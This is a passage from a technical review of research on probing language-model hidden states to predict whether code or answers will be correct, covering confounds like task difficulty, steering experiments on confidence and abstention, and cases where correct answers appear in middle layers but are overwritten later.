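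The layer has to be chosen using only the training data, because picking the layer with the best test result would exaggerate the probe's accuracy. All answers to the same question must also go in the same set, either training or test. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper on the same model put answers to the same question in both sets, which inflated its results because the probe had been trained on other answers to the test questions.

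A probe should also beat signals that take almost no compute, such as prompt length, token probabilities and question difficulty. Difficulty is the hardest to rule out. The cleanest check is within-question AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong answer to the same question, which a probe can't raise just by recognising hard questions. This check needs several answers per question and can only use questions that the model has answered both correctly and incorrectly.

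### Before any code is written

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied this procedure to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 178 of them, or 40%, on its first attempt. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

Each hidden state had 2,560 numbers and there were only about 355 training tasks, so an unrestricted linear probe could have fitted almost any labels perfectly. Di Cicco therefore compressed the states with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most, and added a penalty on large weights. In each of 50 rounds, he set aside a fifth of the tasks, chose the layer and the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the rest, and tested the resulting probe once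 on the fifth he had set aside. Of the eight layers he tried, layer 30 was chosen most often, but all eight did about equally well.

The mean AUROC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so Di Cicco also removed length from the hidden states. For each number $h_j$ in the state, he fitted a straight line on the training tasks that predicted it from the prompt length $L$, and kept only what the line missed:

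$$h_j' = h_j - (\alpha_j + \beta_j L).$$

A probe on these adjusted states still had an AUROC of 0.842. More flexible models of prompt length did no better than 0.657.

Di Cicco did not control for task difficulty, which could account for much of the probe's AUROC of 0.881. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard. In an invented example with equal numbers of each, a model solves 85% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. It then solves 40% overall, like Qwen3-4B, and a score based only on the difficulty label has an AUROC of 0.87. A probe could therefore come close to 0.881 just by recognising a task's difficulty level.

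Comparing answers to the same question can't show whether the probe detects something specific to the model or only the question's difficulty, because every answer to a prompt starts from the same hidden state. The probe can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the task, so it would have to be compared with a difficulty rating or with a probe of another model's hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues made the second comparison on maths problems and found that a model's own states predicted its correctness no better than another model's did.

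Di Cicco gives a margin of ±0.008 for the AUROC, but this covers only the variation between different splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of tasks of the same size, the margin would be nearer ±0.035. The model could also write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so some attempts may have failed because they ran out of tokens. Kirin found a severe case of this on GSM8K, where 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while with 448 tokens the model got 94.2% of its readable answers right. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token run would partly learn to predict which answers run long. Di Cicco tested only one model, so it is unclear how well the result applies to others.

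### A direction for correct code

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones, rather than predicting success from the prompt. They showed a model the same task twice, once with a correct program and once with an incorrect one, and subtracted one last-token hidden state from the other. They repeated this for a number of tasks, subtracted the average difference from each result, and used PCA to find the direction in which the centred differences varied most. Fitting takes a few seconds. A new program's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that direction.

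In the first test, the score had to pick the correct program out of four. The correct one was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the other three were failed attempts by other language models. In the second test, each model wrote ten programs per task, and the score had to put a correct one first. These are the results on the harder benchmark, BigCodeBench, with the direction fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark:

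| | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeLlama-7B | OpenCoder-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the reference solution out of four | 51.1% | 54.4% | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Puts a correct program first among ten of the model's own | 1.4% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| Random choice among the same ten | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 7.6% |

Guessing would pick the reference solution about 25% of the time, and asking the models for their confidence picked it at most 41% of the time. The direction did clearly better in the first test, but in the second it did worse than random choice for all four models. The second test's tasks were very hard, and the differences were only a few tasks per model, so the safest conclusion is that the direction didn't help there.

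One possible explanation is that the direction partly separates reference solutions from code written by language models. Average token probability picked the reference solution only 5% to 6% of the time, far below chance, because the models assigned much higher probabilities to the failed attempts. A direction that captured this difference in style would do well in the first test but be useless in the second, where the same model wrote every program. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also fitted a direction on artificial pairs in which one language model had written both programs. This direction was much worse at picking reference solutions on BigCodeBench, but for three of the four models it ranked the model's own programs slightly better than random choice.

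On HumanEval, the ranking sometimes improved accuracy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the top-ranked program was correct on 85.1% of tasks, compared with 64.5% for random choice and 80.2% for token probability. But a single program sampled at a low temperature, without any ranking, matched that 85.1%. For OpenCoder, the direction fitted on HumanEval lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 63.6%, while the direction fitted on artificial pairs raised it to 80.2%. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues note that few of the ranking differences were statistically significant.

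Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, then varied how they computed the direction, the wording of the prompt, the tokens they read and the source of the training pairs, testing 576 combinations over four models and two benchmarks. No combination was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, averaging the hidden states over the whole program worked better than reading only the last token. One version picked the right program 71% to 77% of the time with averaging, compared with 48% to 54% with the last token. On HumanEval, the last token worked better.

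Using the difference between the average states for correct and incorrect programs, instead of PCA, was the only choice that held up on both benchmarks. This may be because PCA centres the pairwise differences. If every difference is correct minus incorrect, centring removes the part that all the pairs share.

The source of the training pairs mattered most on BigCodeBench. Average accuracy was 52% with pairs from the same benchmark, 35% with pairs from MBPP+ and 22% with artificial pairs, which is no better than guessing. On HumanEval, the figures were 50%, 43% and 42%.

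Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also tried to isolate correctness by making pairs of programs that differed in a single fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted on these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time. Its accuracy at picking the reference solution from among the failed attempts was only 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for a direction fitted on the benchmark's own pairs. On HumanEval the difference was small, 47.6% compared with 52.8%. They conclude that spotting a damaged copy of a program and judging an independent attempt are different abilities.

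This result also fits the style explanation, because the two programs in a single-fault pair share an author. Adding faulty programs that a language model had rewritten didn't improve the result on BigCodeBench, which is evidence against that explanation, but those rewrites still followed the structure of the reference solution.

### Where other signals do as well

A model's own probabilities can match a probe at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps. They also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model that writes from left to right, on 448 programs for 56 MBPP+ problems. The within-question AUROC was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the program's log probability.

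For the diffusion model DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842. The entropy of the model's token probabilities, averaged over the finished program, gave 0.838, and a confidence score computed after masking the program again gave 0.798. The comparison used only 95 programs for 19 problems, so the probe's 0.004 lead over entropy means very little. Miglani and colleagues also picked the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe.

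Their probes responded to more than style. After small changes to working programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", the DiffuCoder probe ranked versions that passed the tests above those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.670 on MBPP+ and 0.692 on HumanEval+.

Kirin studied a looped model, Ouro-RLTT, which runs its 48 layers four times per token, giving four hidden states at each layer. The model answered logic questions as true, false or unknown. A probe read only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. On a first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

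Most of that lead disappeared once difficulty was taken into account. On a second set of 1,164 questions that required longer proofs, the token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.530. Adding facts about the question, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules, raised this to 0.681, level with the probe's 0.683. Adding the probe as well gave 0.734, but this gain of 0.053 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kirin warns that these results don't measure how much of the probe's information is about difficulty. The facts about the question also included which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

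Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's predictions. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and facts about the question. But much of this information was also in the visible text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right, and a fine-tuned language model given the same tokens did about as well as the probe.

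| Model and test | Probe AUROC | Best other signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, within problems | 0.677 | 0.703, log probability of the program |
| DiffuCoder, within problems | 0.842 | 0.838, token entropy |
| Ouro-RLTT, second set, across questions | 0.683 | 0.681, token probabilities and question facts |
| Ouro-RLTT, second set, within questions | 0.740 | 0.75, words in the same text |

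The probe and the text classifier may both have been detecting how soon the model reached its conclusion. In 78% of a larger sample of pairs, the model reached its conclusion sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, which is about chance. On GSM8K and on another version of the model, the within-question results were too uncertain to show any signal.

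When Kirin already had the agreement among several finished samples, adding the early probe also didn't measurably improve decisions about when to abstain. The probe's advantages are that it can give a warning after 48 tokens and needs only one answer.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the same information. The researcher trains the probe from outside, and it can pick up anything in the hidden state that tends to accompany success. The model's later layers may ignore that part of the state. To find out whether it affects behaviour, researchers can change the hidden state and see what the model does. In activation steering, they add a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the state while the model is running,

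$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push.

Steering towards correctness hasn't made programs more correct. DiffuCoder solved 15 of 30 tasks without steering, 14 when Miglani and colleagues steered it towards passing programs, and 5 when they steered it the other way. They suggest that a general correctness signal is too coarse to repair programs, because one failing program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm. Kirin also tried several ways of using probe signals to improve the looped model's answers, and none worked.

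Steering has a much clearer effect on whether a model answers at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which also tested how well models follow a stated threshold, began with 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers first had GPT-4o choose an answer and calculated its confidence from the token probabilities after temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

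GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones it declined far better than did the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Accuracy was 63.7% on all the questions and only 69.1% on those it answered. The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90, so applying an external threshold to it at the same coverage should have given much higher accuracy.

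For the steering experiment, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states they could read and change. They averaged the hidden states separately for 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes, so steering mostly changed how willing the model was to answer.

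This is good evidence that the direction influences abstention, but weaker evidence that general confidence does. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so a direction built from that gap might act partly on the option to decline. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in probability between answering and declining, and about a quarter to a change in how confidence affects the decision.

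The researchers also checked whether Gemma's decisions to abstain relied on hidden knowledge of which answers were right. A probe on the state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the model's token-based confidence. After the researchers accounted for token-based and stated confidence, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, essentially chance. So Gemma seems to abstain when its confidence is low, whether or not that low confidence is justified. However, the probe detected so little about correctness that the test couldn't have found much reliance on such knowledge.

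Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B's hidden states that influences how it reasons. They used artificial conversations in which a model has to guess an unstated rule, and compared hidden states before and after its text satisfies the rule. On competition maths problems, pushing the hidden states along this direction made Qwen more likely to say its partial solution would turn out correct and less likely to go back and change its approach. Pushing them the other way had the opposite effects.

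The direction tracks confidence more closely than correctness. It scored working programs higher than damaged ones, but it separated the originals more clearly from programs with shortened variable names than from programs with real bugs, even though renaming variables doesn't break a program. Jiang and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen to prefer particular words, such as "accordion". When told to use their preferred word in variable names, these copies wrote fewer comments and explanations in their code, as they did when steered towards high confidence.

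### What stated confidence leaves out

In the abstention study, stated confidence only partly matched token-based confidence, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four models tested, but it improved predictions of when they would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the token-based measure.

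A linear probe on Gemma's hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence. The hidden state also contained much information about each measure that the other measure lacked. Adding the hidden state to token-based confidence explained a further 27% of the variation in stated confidence, while adding token-based confidence to the hidden state explained almost nothing more. The probe could predict neither measure from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the answer options appeared.

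*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with probes that predict correctness. The study tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model stated its confidence before and after answering, and the probes read its hidden states at the same two points. Before the answer, the probes' AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of stated confidence, depending on the subject. After the answer, it was 0.07 to 0.15 higher.

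ECE fell by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logical questions, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 in maths. This comparison gives the probes an advantage, because Kale trained them on labelled answers and left the stated confidence uncorrected. Platt scaling could have removed much of the gap in ECE using the same labels. It couldn't have closed the gap in AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The hidden states therefore did help to rank the answers, though some of that help may again come from recognising difficult questions.

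Hidden states read after the answer generally gave better calibrated predictions, but they are available only after the model has written its answer. Kale therefore trained a second probe on the hidden states from before the answer, using the first probe's probabilities as targets instead of right-or-wrong labels. A target of 0.7 gives the second probe more information than the label "correct" because it distinguishes a less certain correct answer from a more certain one. This recovered much of the improvement in calibration without requiring the model to write an answer, and it carried over to other datasets in the same subject.

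## When the correct answer is inside the model but not in its output

A correctness probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Another kind of probe reads the answer from a hidden state, and sometimes finds the correct one even though the model goes on to output something else. In *From Brewing to Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when language models predict the result of a short Python program. One of their programs starts with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, replaces the pair $(a, b)$ with $(b, a+1)$ four times, and returns $a$. The pair becomes (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and then (5, 6), so the result is 5.

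The study used 24,300 generated programs, 4,050 in each of six families. Value-tracking programs pass a digit unchanged through functions or containers. Computing programs do several steps of arithmetic, conditional programs choose between branches, and function-call programs pass a value through nested functions that change it. The last two families do the same calculations, one with a loop and the other with every step written out. Every result is a single digit, which the model has to give as its next token, without first writing out any reasoning. The study covered 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

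### Two readings of each layer

Both readings use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The first is a linear probe that chooses among the ten digits and an eleventh class for results that aren't a single digit. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer, program family and model, and got the labels by running the programs. The answer counts as available at a layer if that layer's probe gives the correct digit the highest probability.

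The second reading tests whether the model's own remaining layers can turn the same state into the answer. The researchers copy the state into a second prompt, which contains the question but not the code, and let the later layers finish the computation. Those layers have no access to the code, so any information about it has to come from the copied state.

The question alone makes some digits more likely than others, so the researchers also run the question without the copied state and subtract those logits. Suppose the question alone gives "1" a logit of 3 and "5" a logit of 1, and adding the copied state raises them to 3.5 and 3. Subtracting leaves 0.5 for "1" and 2 for "5", so the reading is 5, although the model would have output 1. The answer is ready at the first layer where this reading and the probe both give the correct digit.

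In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer first became available 14% of the way through the model, on average, and became ready 50% of the way through. Chen and colleagues call the interval between these two points "brewing". For programs that reached both points, brewing lasted an average of 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth. The average was between 24% and 42% of depth in each of the 16 models.

A longer interval doesn't mean a harder task. The interval averaged 13.7 layers for value tracking, the easiest family, and 9.2 for computing. About 38% of the computing programs never became ready and so have no interval, which means the computing average covers mostly the easier programs.

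### Four outcomes

A program is resolved if the answer becomes ready and the model outputs it, and overprocessed if the answer becomes ready but the output is wrong. For the remaining programs, the researchers average the second reading over the last quarter of the layers. Such a program is misresolved if some digit has an average probability of at least 0.5, and unresolved otherwise.

The program with $a$ and $b$ could end in any of these ways. The readings in this table are invented:

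| Outcome | First available | First ready | Last seven layers | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | Layer 4 | Layer 15 | 5 stays in the lead | 5 |
| Overprocessed | Layer 4 | Layer 15 | 6 overtakes 5 | 6 |
| Misresolved | Layer 4 | Never | 4 averages 0.8 | 4 |
| Unresolved | Layer 4 | Never | No digit averages above 0.3 | 3 |

These are the measured results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The share of correct outputs is calculated from the paper's counts:

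| Family | Probe right at its best layer | Output right | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value tracking | 95.7% | 77% | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Conditional | 86.2% | 64% | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Loop | 93.2% | 42% | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Unrolled loop | 93.6% | 35% | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| Computing | 81.6% | 33% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
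| Function call | 72.2% | 32% | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |

Across all six families, 41.5% of the programs were resolved, 26.4% overprocessed, 8.5% misresolved and 23.7% unresolved. These shares exclude the 2.7% of programs for which the probe was not right at any layer. Nearly half of the model's wrong outputs were overprocessed, meaning the correct answer had counted as ready at an earlier layer.

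The published outcome counts for this model probably come from only 4,860 test programs, scaled up to 24,300. The counts are all multiples of five, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the programs for testing.

Larger models mainly had fewer unresolved programs. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model, the unresolved share fell from 44% to 14% and the resolved share rose from 19% to 50%. The overprocessed share showed no steady trend and stayed between 22% and 34%.

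### More steps and deeper calls

Extra arithmetic and deeper function calls both made the model much less accurate, but Chen and colleagues argue that the two changes caused errors at different stages. When computing programs went from two steps to four, the share of overprocessed cases, in which the model lost an answer that had been ready, rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When function calls went from one level of nesting to three, the share of unresolved cases, in which the answer never became ready, rose from 19.1% to 57.4%.

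The contrast is less clean than those figures suggest. Resolved and overprocessed programs together make up all those that became ready, so it is possible to work out how many of the ready answers reached the output:

| Programs | Became ready | Output right, among those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing, 2 steps | 68% | 63% |
| Computing, 4 steps | 60% | 21% |
| Function calls, 1 level | 78% | 78% |
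| Function calls, 3 levels | 40% | 6% |

Extra arithmetic lowered accuracy almost entirely by making the model lose answers after they were ready. Deeper function calls also halved the share of programs that became ready, and the model then answered only 6% of those correctly. Random guessing would get 10% of single-digit answers right, so 6% is suspiciously low for answers the model had supposedly worked out. Many of them may have counted as ready by luck.

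Other changes produced confident errors. The misresolved share was 18.5% for branches that depended on a true-or-false flag and about 6% for branches that compared numbers. The unresolved share also depended on how a calculation was written. In programs that update two variables together, it was 23.5% when the code used a loop and 53.6% when it listed the same steps one by one.

### How many of the matches are luck?

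Among the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got wrong, the probe was right at one or more of the 28 layers for 95.5%. Guessing a random digit at each layer would be right at least once about 95% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{28} \approx 0.95$. The layers of a real model aren't independent, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but being right at some layer is clearly a very weak test.

Chen and colleagues reply with a stricter version that requires the probe to be right at two or three layers in a row. A random guesser would manage two in a row 22% of the time and three in a row about 2% of the time. But neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a lucky guess at one layer is likely to repeat at the next. The researchers also found that the probability the probe gives to the correct digit is well above chance by the average layer where the answer first becomes available. Their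 narrow confidence intervals for that layer account only for sampling noise, not for lucky first hits.

The accuracy of the probe at its best single layer is better evidence of availability, because it doesn't allow 28 attempts. On computing programs, the best probe was right 82% of the time and the model's output only 33%. But the probe may be doing some of the work. Suppose a hidden state contains the numbers to be added but not their total $s$. A linear probe can give each digit $k$ the score

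$$ks - \frac{k^2}{2},$$

which is highest for the digit closest to $s$. It has then done the addition itself, using numbers that the model had only copied.

The loop programs allow an even easier shortcut. A third of them just add 0, 1, 2 and so on to a starting value between 0 and 4, and by the paper's description only 14 such sums have a single-digit result. Function and variable names vary, but the same few sums recur in the training and test programs, so a probe can memorize their results. This may be why the probe was already right at the first layer for at least half of the loop programs, long before the model could have worked through a loop. High availability therefore shows only that the hidden state contains enough information to find the answer, not that the model has found it.

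Readiness is less likely to be spurious, because the second reading uses the model's own layers and no labels. But each layer still gives it another chance to match the correct answer. On computing and function-call programs, that reading was right at most 35% to 40% of the time at any single layer, yet 57% to 62% of the programs became ready at some layer. For Llama-2-7B, the reading was right no more than 20% of the time on these two families, and the model had the highest overprocessed share of all 16 models (41%). Lucky matches would produce this pattern, because a brief match followed by a wrong output counts as overprocessed.

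One of the paper's own checks supports the same conclusion. By default, the probe's top digit counts however low its probability. When the researchers required a probability of at least 0.3, the overprocessed share across all models fell from about 30% to 9%, and most of the programs that left that category became unresolved. The resolved share barely changed. The claim that models often work out an answer and then lose it therefore depends heavily on moments when the probe only slightly favoured the correct digit.

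Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced 13% of its correct outputs without passing through readiness, and Chen and colleagues describe readiness as a strong correlate of correctness rather than a requirement. Among value-tracking programs that never became ready, the model got 41% right. The labels "misresolved" and "unresolved" therefore include some programs that the model answered correctly.

The programs are also much simpler than real software. Each is a few lines long and tests one kind of operation, and every answer is one digit, except in a pilot with two-digit results. A model writing a function produces hundreds of tokens, and many different functions are correct, so there is no single answer for a probe to read. The researchers also tested the models on CRUXEval-O, an outside benchmark for predicting program outputs, but only to confirm that the stronger models did better on it too.

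### Restoring a lost answer

The researchers also changed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to test whether its output would change to match. In the first experiment, they copied a state into a short neutral prompt and recorded the model's top token. States from the first ready layer produced the correct digit 20% to 44% of the time, depending on the program family, compared with 3% to 18% for states from two to eight layers earlier. Part of this increase is expected, because the researchers had chosen the layer for passing a similar test. Even so, most of the states that counted as ready didn't produce the correct digit.

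For overprocessed programs, they mixed the state from the first ready layer into a later layer of the same run:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = 0.7\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{later}} + 0.3\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{ready}}.$$

Two layers further on, this corrected an average of 47.8% of the overprocessed programs, ranging from 37% for function calls to 67% for value tracking. Completely replacing the later state corrected only 10.4%, mainly because early states contain much smaller numbers than late ones.

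The same mixture left only 77% of the resolved programs correct. Applying it to every program that had become ready would correct roughly 12 in every 100 programs overall and spoil about 7. The experiment also let the model choose only among digits. In one group of 112 overprocessed cases, 28 of the original outputs hadn't been digits, so this restriction alone may have corrected some programs.

For unresolved programs, the researchers took the state from the first layer where the answer was available and mixed it into one of the last few layers. This gave a correct output in 22% to 38% of cases, depending on the family, and left at least 84% of resolved programs correct. The gain may be smaller than it seems, because between 11% and 41% of the programs that never became ready had correct outputs anyway, and the researchers don't mention excluding those when they describe the experiment.

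Both repairs require the correct answer, because the researchers used it to find the layer from which they took the state. The experiments can help explain the model's errors, but a user couldn't apply the repairs to a new program without already knowing its answer.

Chen and colleagues also found that in 65 of 82 overprocessed cases, the wrong digit overtook the correct one in the last six layers. In the cases where attention blocks seemed responsible, removing the part of their output that favoured the wrong digit corrected 17% to 19%, while removing a random part corrected none. This supports the idea that late layers overwrite a correct answer in at least a minority of cases. The mechanism varied between models, with feed-forward blocks doing most of the overwriting in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

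The late layers also explain part of the advantage of loops over written-out steps. In 107 matched pairs, the model processed the two versions almost identically up to layer 21. After that, the feed-forward blocks raised the logit of the correct digit more in the loop version. Copying the output of two of those blocks into the written-out version closed 83% of the gap in that logit but corrected only 19% of the 70 wrong answers.

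### A confidence score from two readings

A model may output 4 even when an earlier hidden state contains enough information to give the correct answer, 5. The token probability of 4 and the agreement among samples can both still be close to 1. Comparing the model's output with a probe's prediction from that hidden state could reveal the conflict.

Chen and colleagues turn this comparison into a score,

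$$\rho = (1 - \hat{h})(1 - \hat{\delta})\,\hat{a},$$

with all three quantities averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

- $\hat{h}$ is the entropy of the second reading, divided by its maximum, $\ln 10$. It is near 0 when the remaining layers strongly favour one digit and 1 when all ten digits are equally likely.
- $\hat{\delta}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two readings, divided by its maximum, $\ln 2$. It is 0 when the probe and the remaining layers give every digit the same probability.
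- $\hat{a}$ is the share of layers at which both readings have the same top digit.

If both readings firmly give 5, the values might be 0.1, 0.1 and 1, for a score of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If the remaining layers firmly give 4 and the probe gives 5, the values might be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for a score of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018. The final output could be equally confident in both cases. Because the score is a product, one small factor is enough to make it low.

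Across all models, the score separated resolved programs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.850. The AUROC ranged from 0.764 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.901 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Another part of the paper gives 0.888 for what appears to be the same comparison. The entropy of the second reading alone had an AUROC of 0.720.

The score needs no label for a new program, but its probes were trained on thousands of labelled programs. The probes were also far more accurate than the model on most of these tasks. Checking the model's answer against a probe is like checking it against a better predictor, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the model has an internal signal for whether its own answer is correct. These programs are so short that running them would be simpler than using the model or the probes.

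The AUROC also measures how well the score identifies resolved programs, which aren't quite the same as correct ones. The paper's comparison of single signals omits the probability of the output digit, the easiest alternative to compute, so we can't tell how much the two readings add to the confidence a user already has.

Telling the failures apart is harder. A sustained rise in entropy over the late layers was the best single sign of overprocessing, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the family. But simple formulas for sorting programs into the four outcomes, plus a fifth class for answers that were never available, were only 55% accurate. For overprocessed programs, their recall was 35% and their precision was 41%. An operator could use the score to decide when to abstain, but not to choose reliably between stopping early, which might save an overprocessed answer, and computing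 for longer, which might help an unresolved one.

### Reading the layers without a digit probe

Other methods read the middle layers without learning from correct answers. The oldest is the logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it multiplies an intermediate hidden state $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ by the matrix $W_U$ that normally produces the final logits:

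$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathbf{h}_\ell.$$

This shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method assumes that the state is already in the form the final matrix takes as input, which is often false in earlier layers. It also skips the remaining layers, whereas the readiness test runs them.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, first passes the state through a small linear correction learned for each layer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) notes that this correction is trained to match the model's own final output rather than the true answer. If a tuned lens decodes the correct digit from the middle of the model and a wrong one at the end, the correct digit can't have come from labels, as it could with the digit probe.

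The layer where an answer seems to appear depends on the method used to decode it. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens decoded the middle layers with 5% to 8% accuracy and the tuned lens with 30% to 36%. The tuned lens also revealed one computation six layers earlier than the logit lens did. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on a 12-layer model predicting ordinary text. At the seventh layer, the logit lens gave the correct next token 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%, but at the last layer both reached 39.0%.

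Some of the 10.7-layer interval between availability and readiness may be layers the model uses to put an answer into usable form, and some may only reflect the difference in sensitivity between a trained readout and a less sensitive one. Applying a tuned lens to the same programs would help separate these two effects.

Lens studies support the idea that a correct prediction can appear in one layer and disappear in a later one. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where models suppress the correct count when counting characters. But a lens, like a probe, can't show whether the model uses the information.

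### Answers hidden in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can also have the information for a correct answer without stating it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic and language. They had each model solve a question step by step, then copied hidden states from that solution, one at a time, into a prompt asking for the answer alone. On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's led to the correct answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues had earlier found such states even in maths solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

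A linear probe predicted which states would work on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. LLaMA got only 0.4% of multistep arithmetic questions right when it answered directly, yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on them, so it wasn't just recognising questions the model could answer anyway. For Qwen on questions about causes, however, the probe was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

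Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question by averaging the states that had worked and subtracting half the average of those that hadn't. Before the model gave a direct answer, they turned its last hidden state to point in that direction. LLaMA's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%, higher than with step-by-step reasoning (69% and 77%). The models wrote 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as they did when reasoning step by step. On one arithmetic question, the model answered −40 directly and 80 with step-by-step reasoning, but gave the correct answer, 48, after its hidden state was turned.

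These gains depend on knowing the correct answer, because the researchers used it to sort the states. A direction built from states that produced 48 may mainly carry the number 48 into the new prompt. When the researchers averaged the directions over a whole task and used that average for every question, the gain disappeared, and accuracy was 46% for LLaMA and 50% for Qwen. A developer using the method on a new question would need to predict the right direction from the question alone, which Mehrafarin and Konstas leave to future work.
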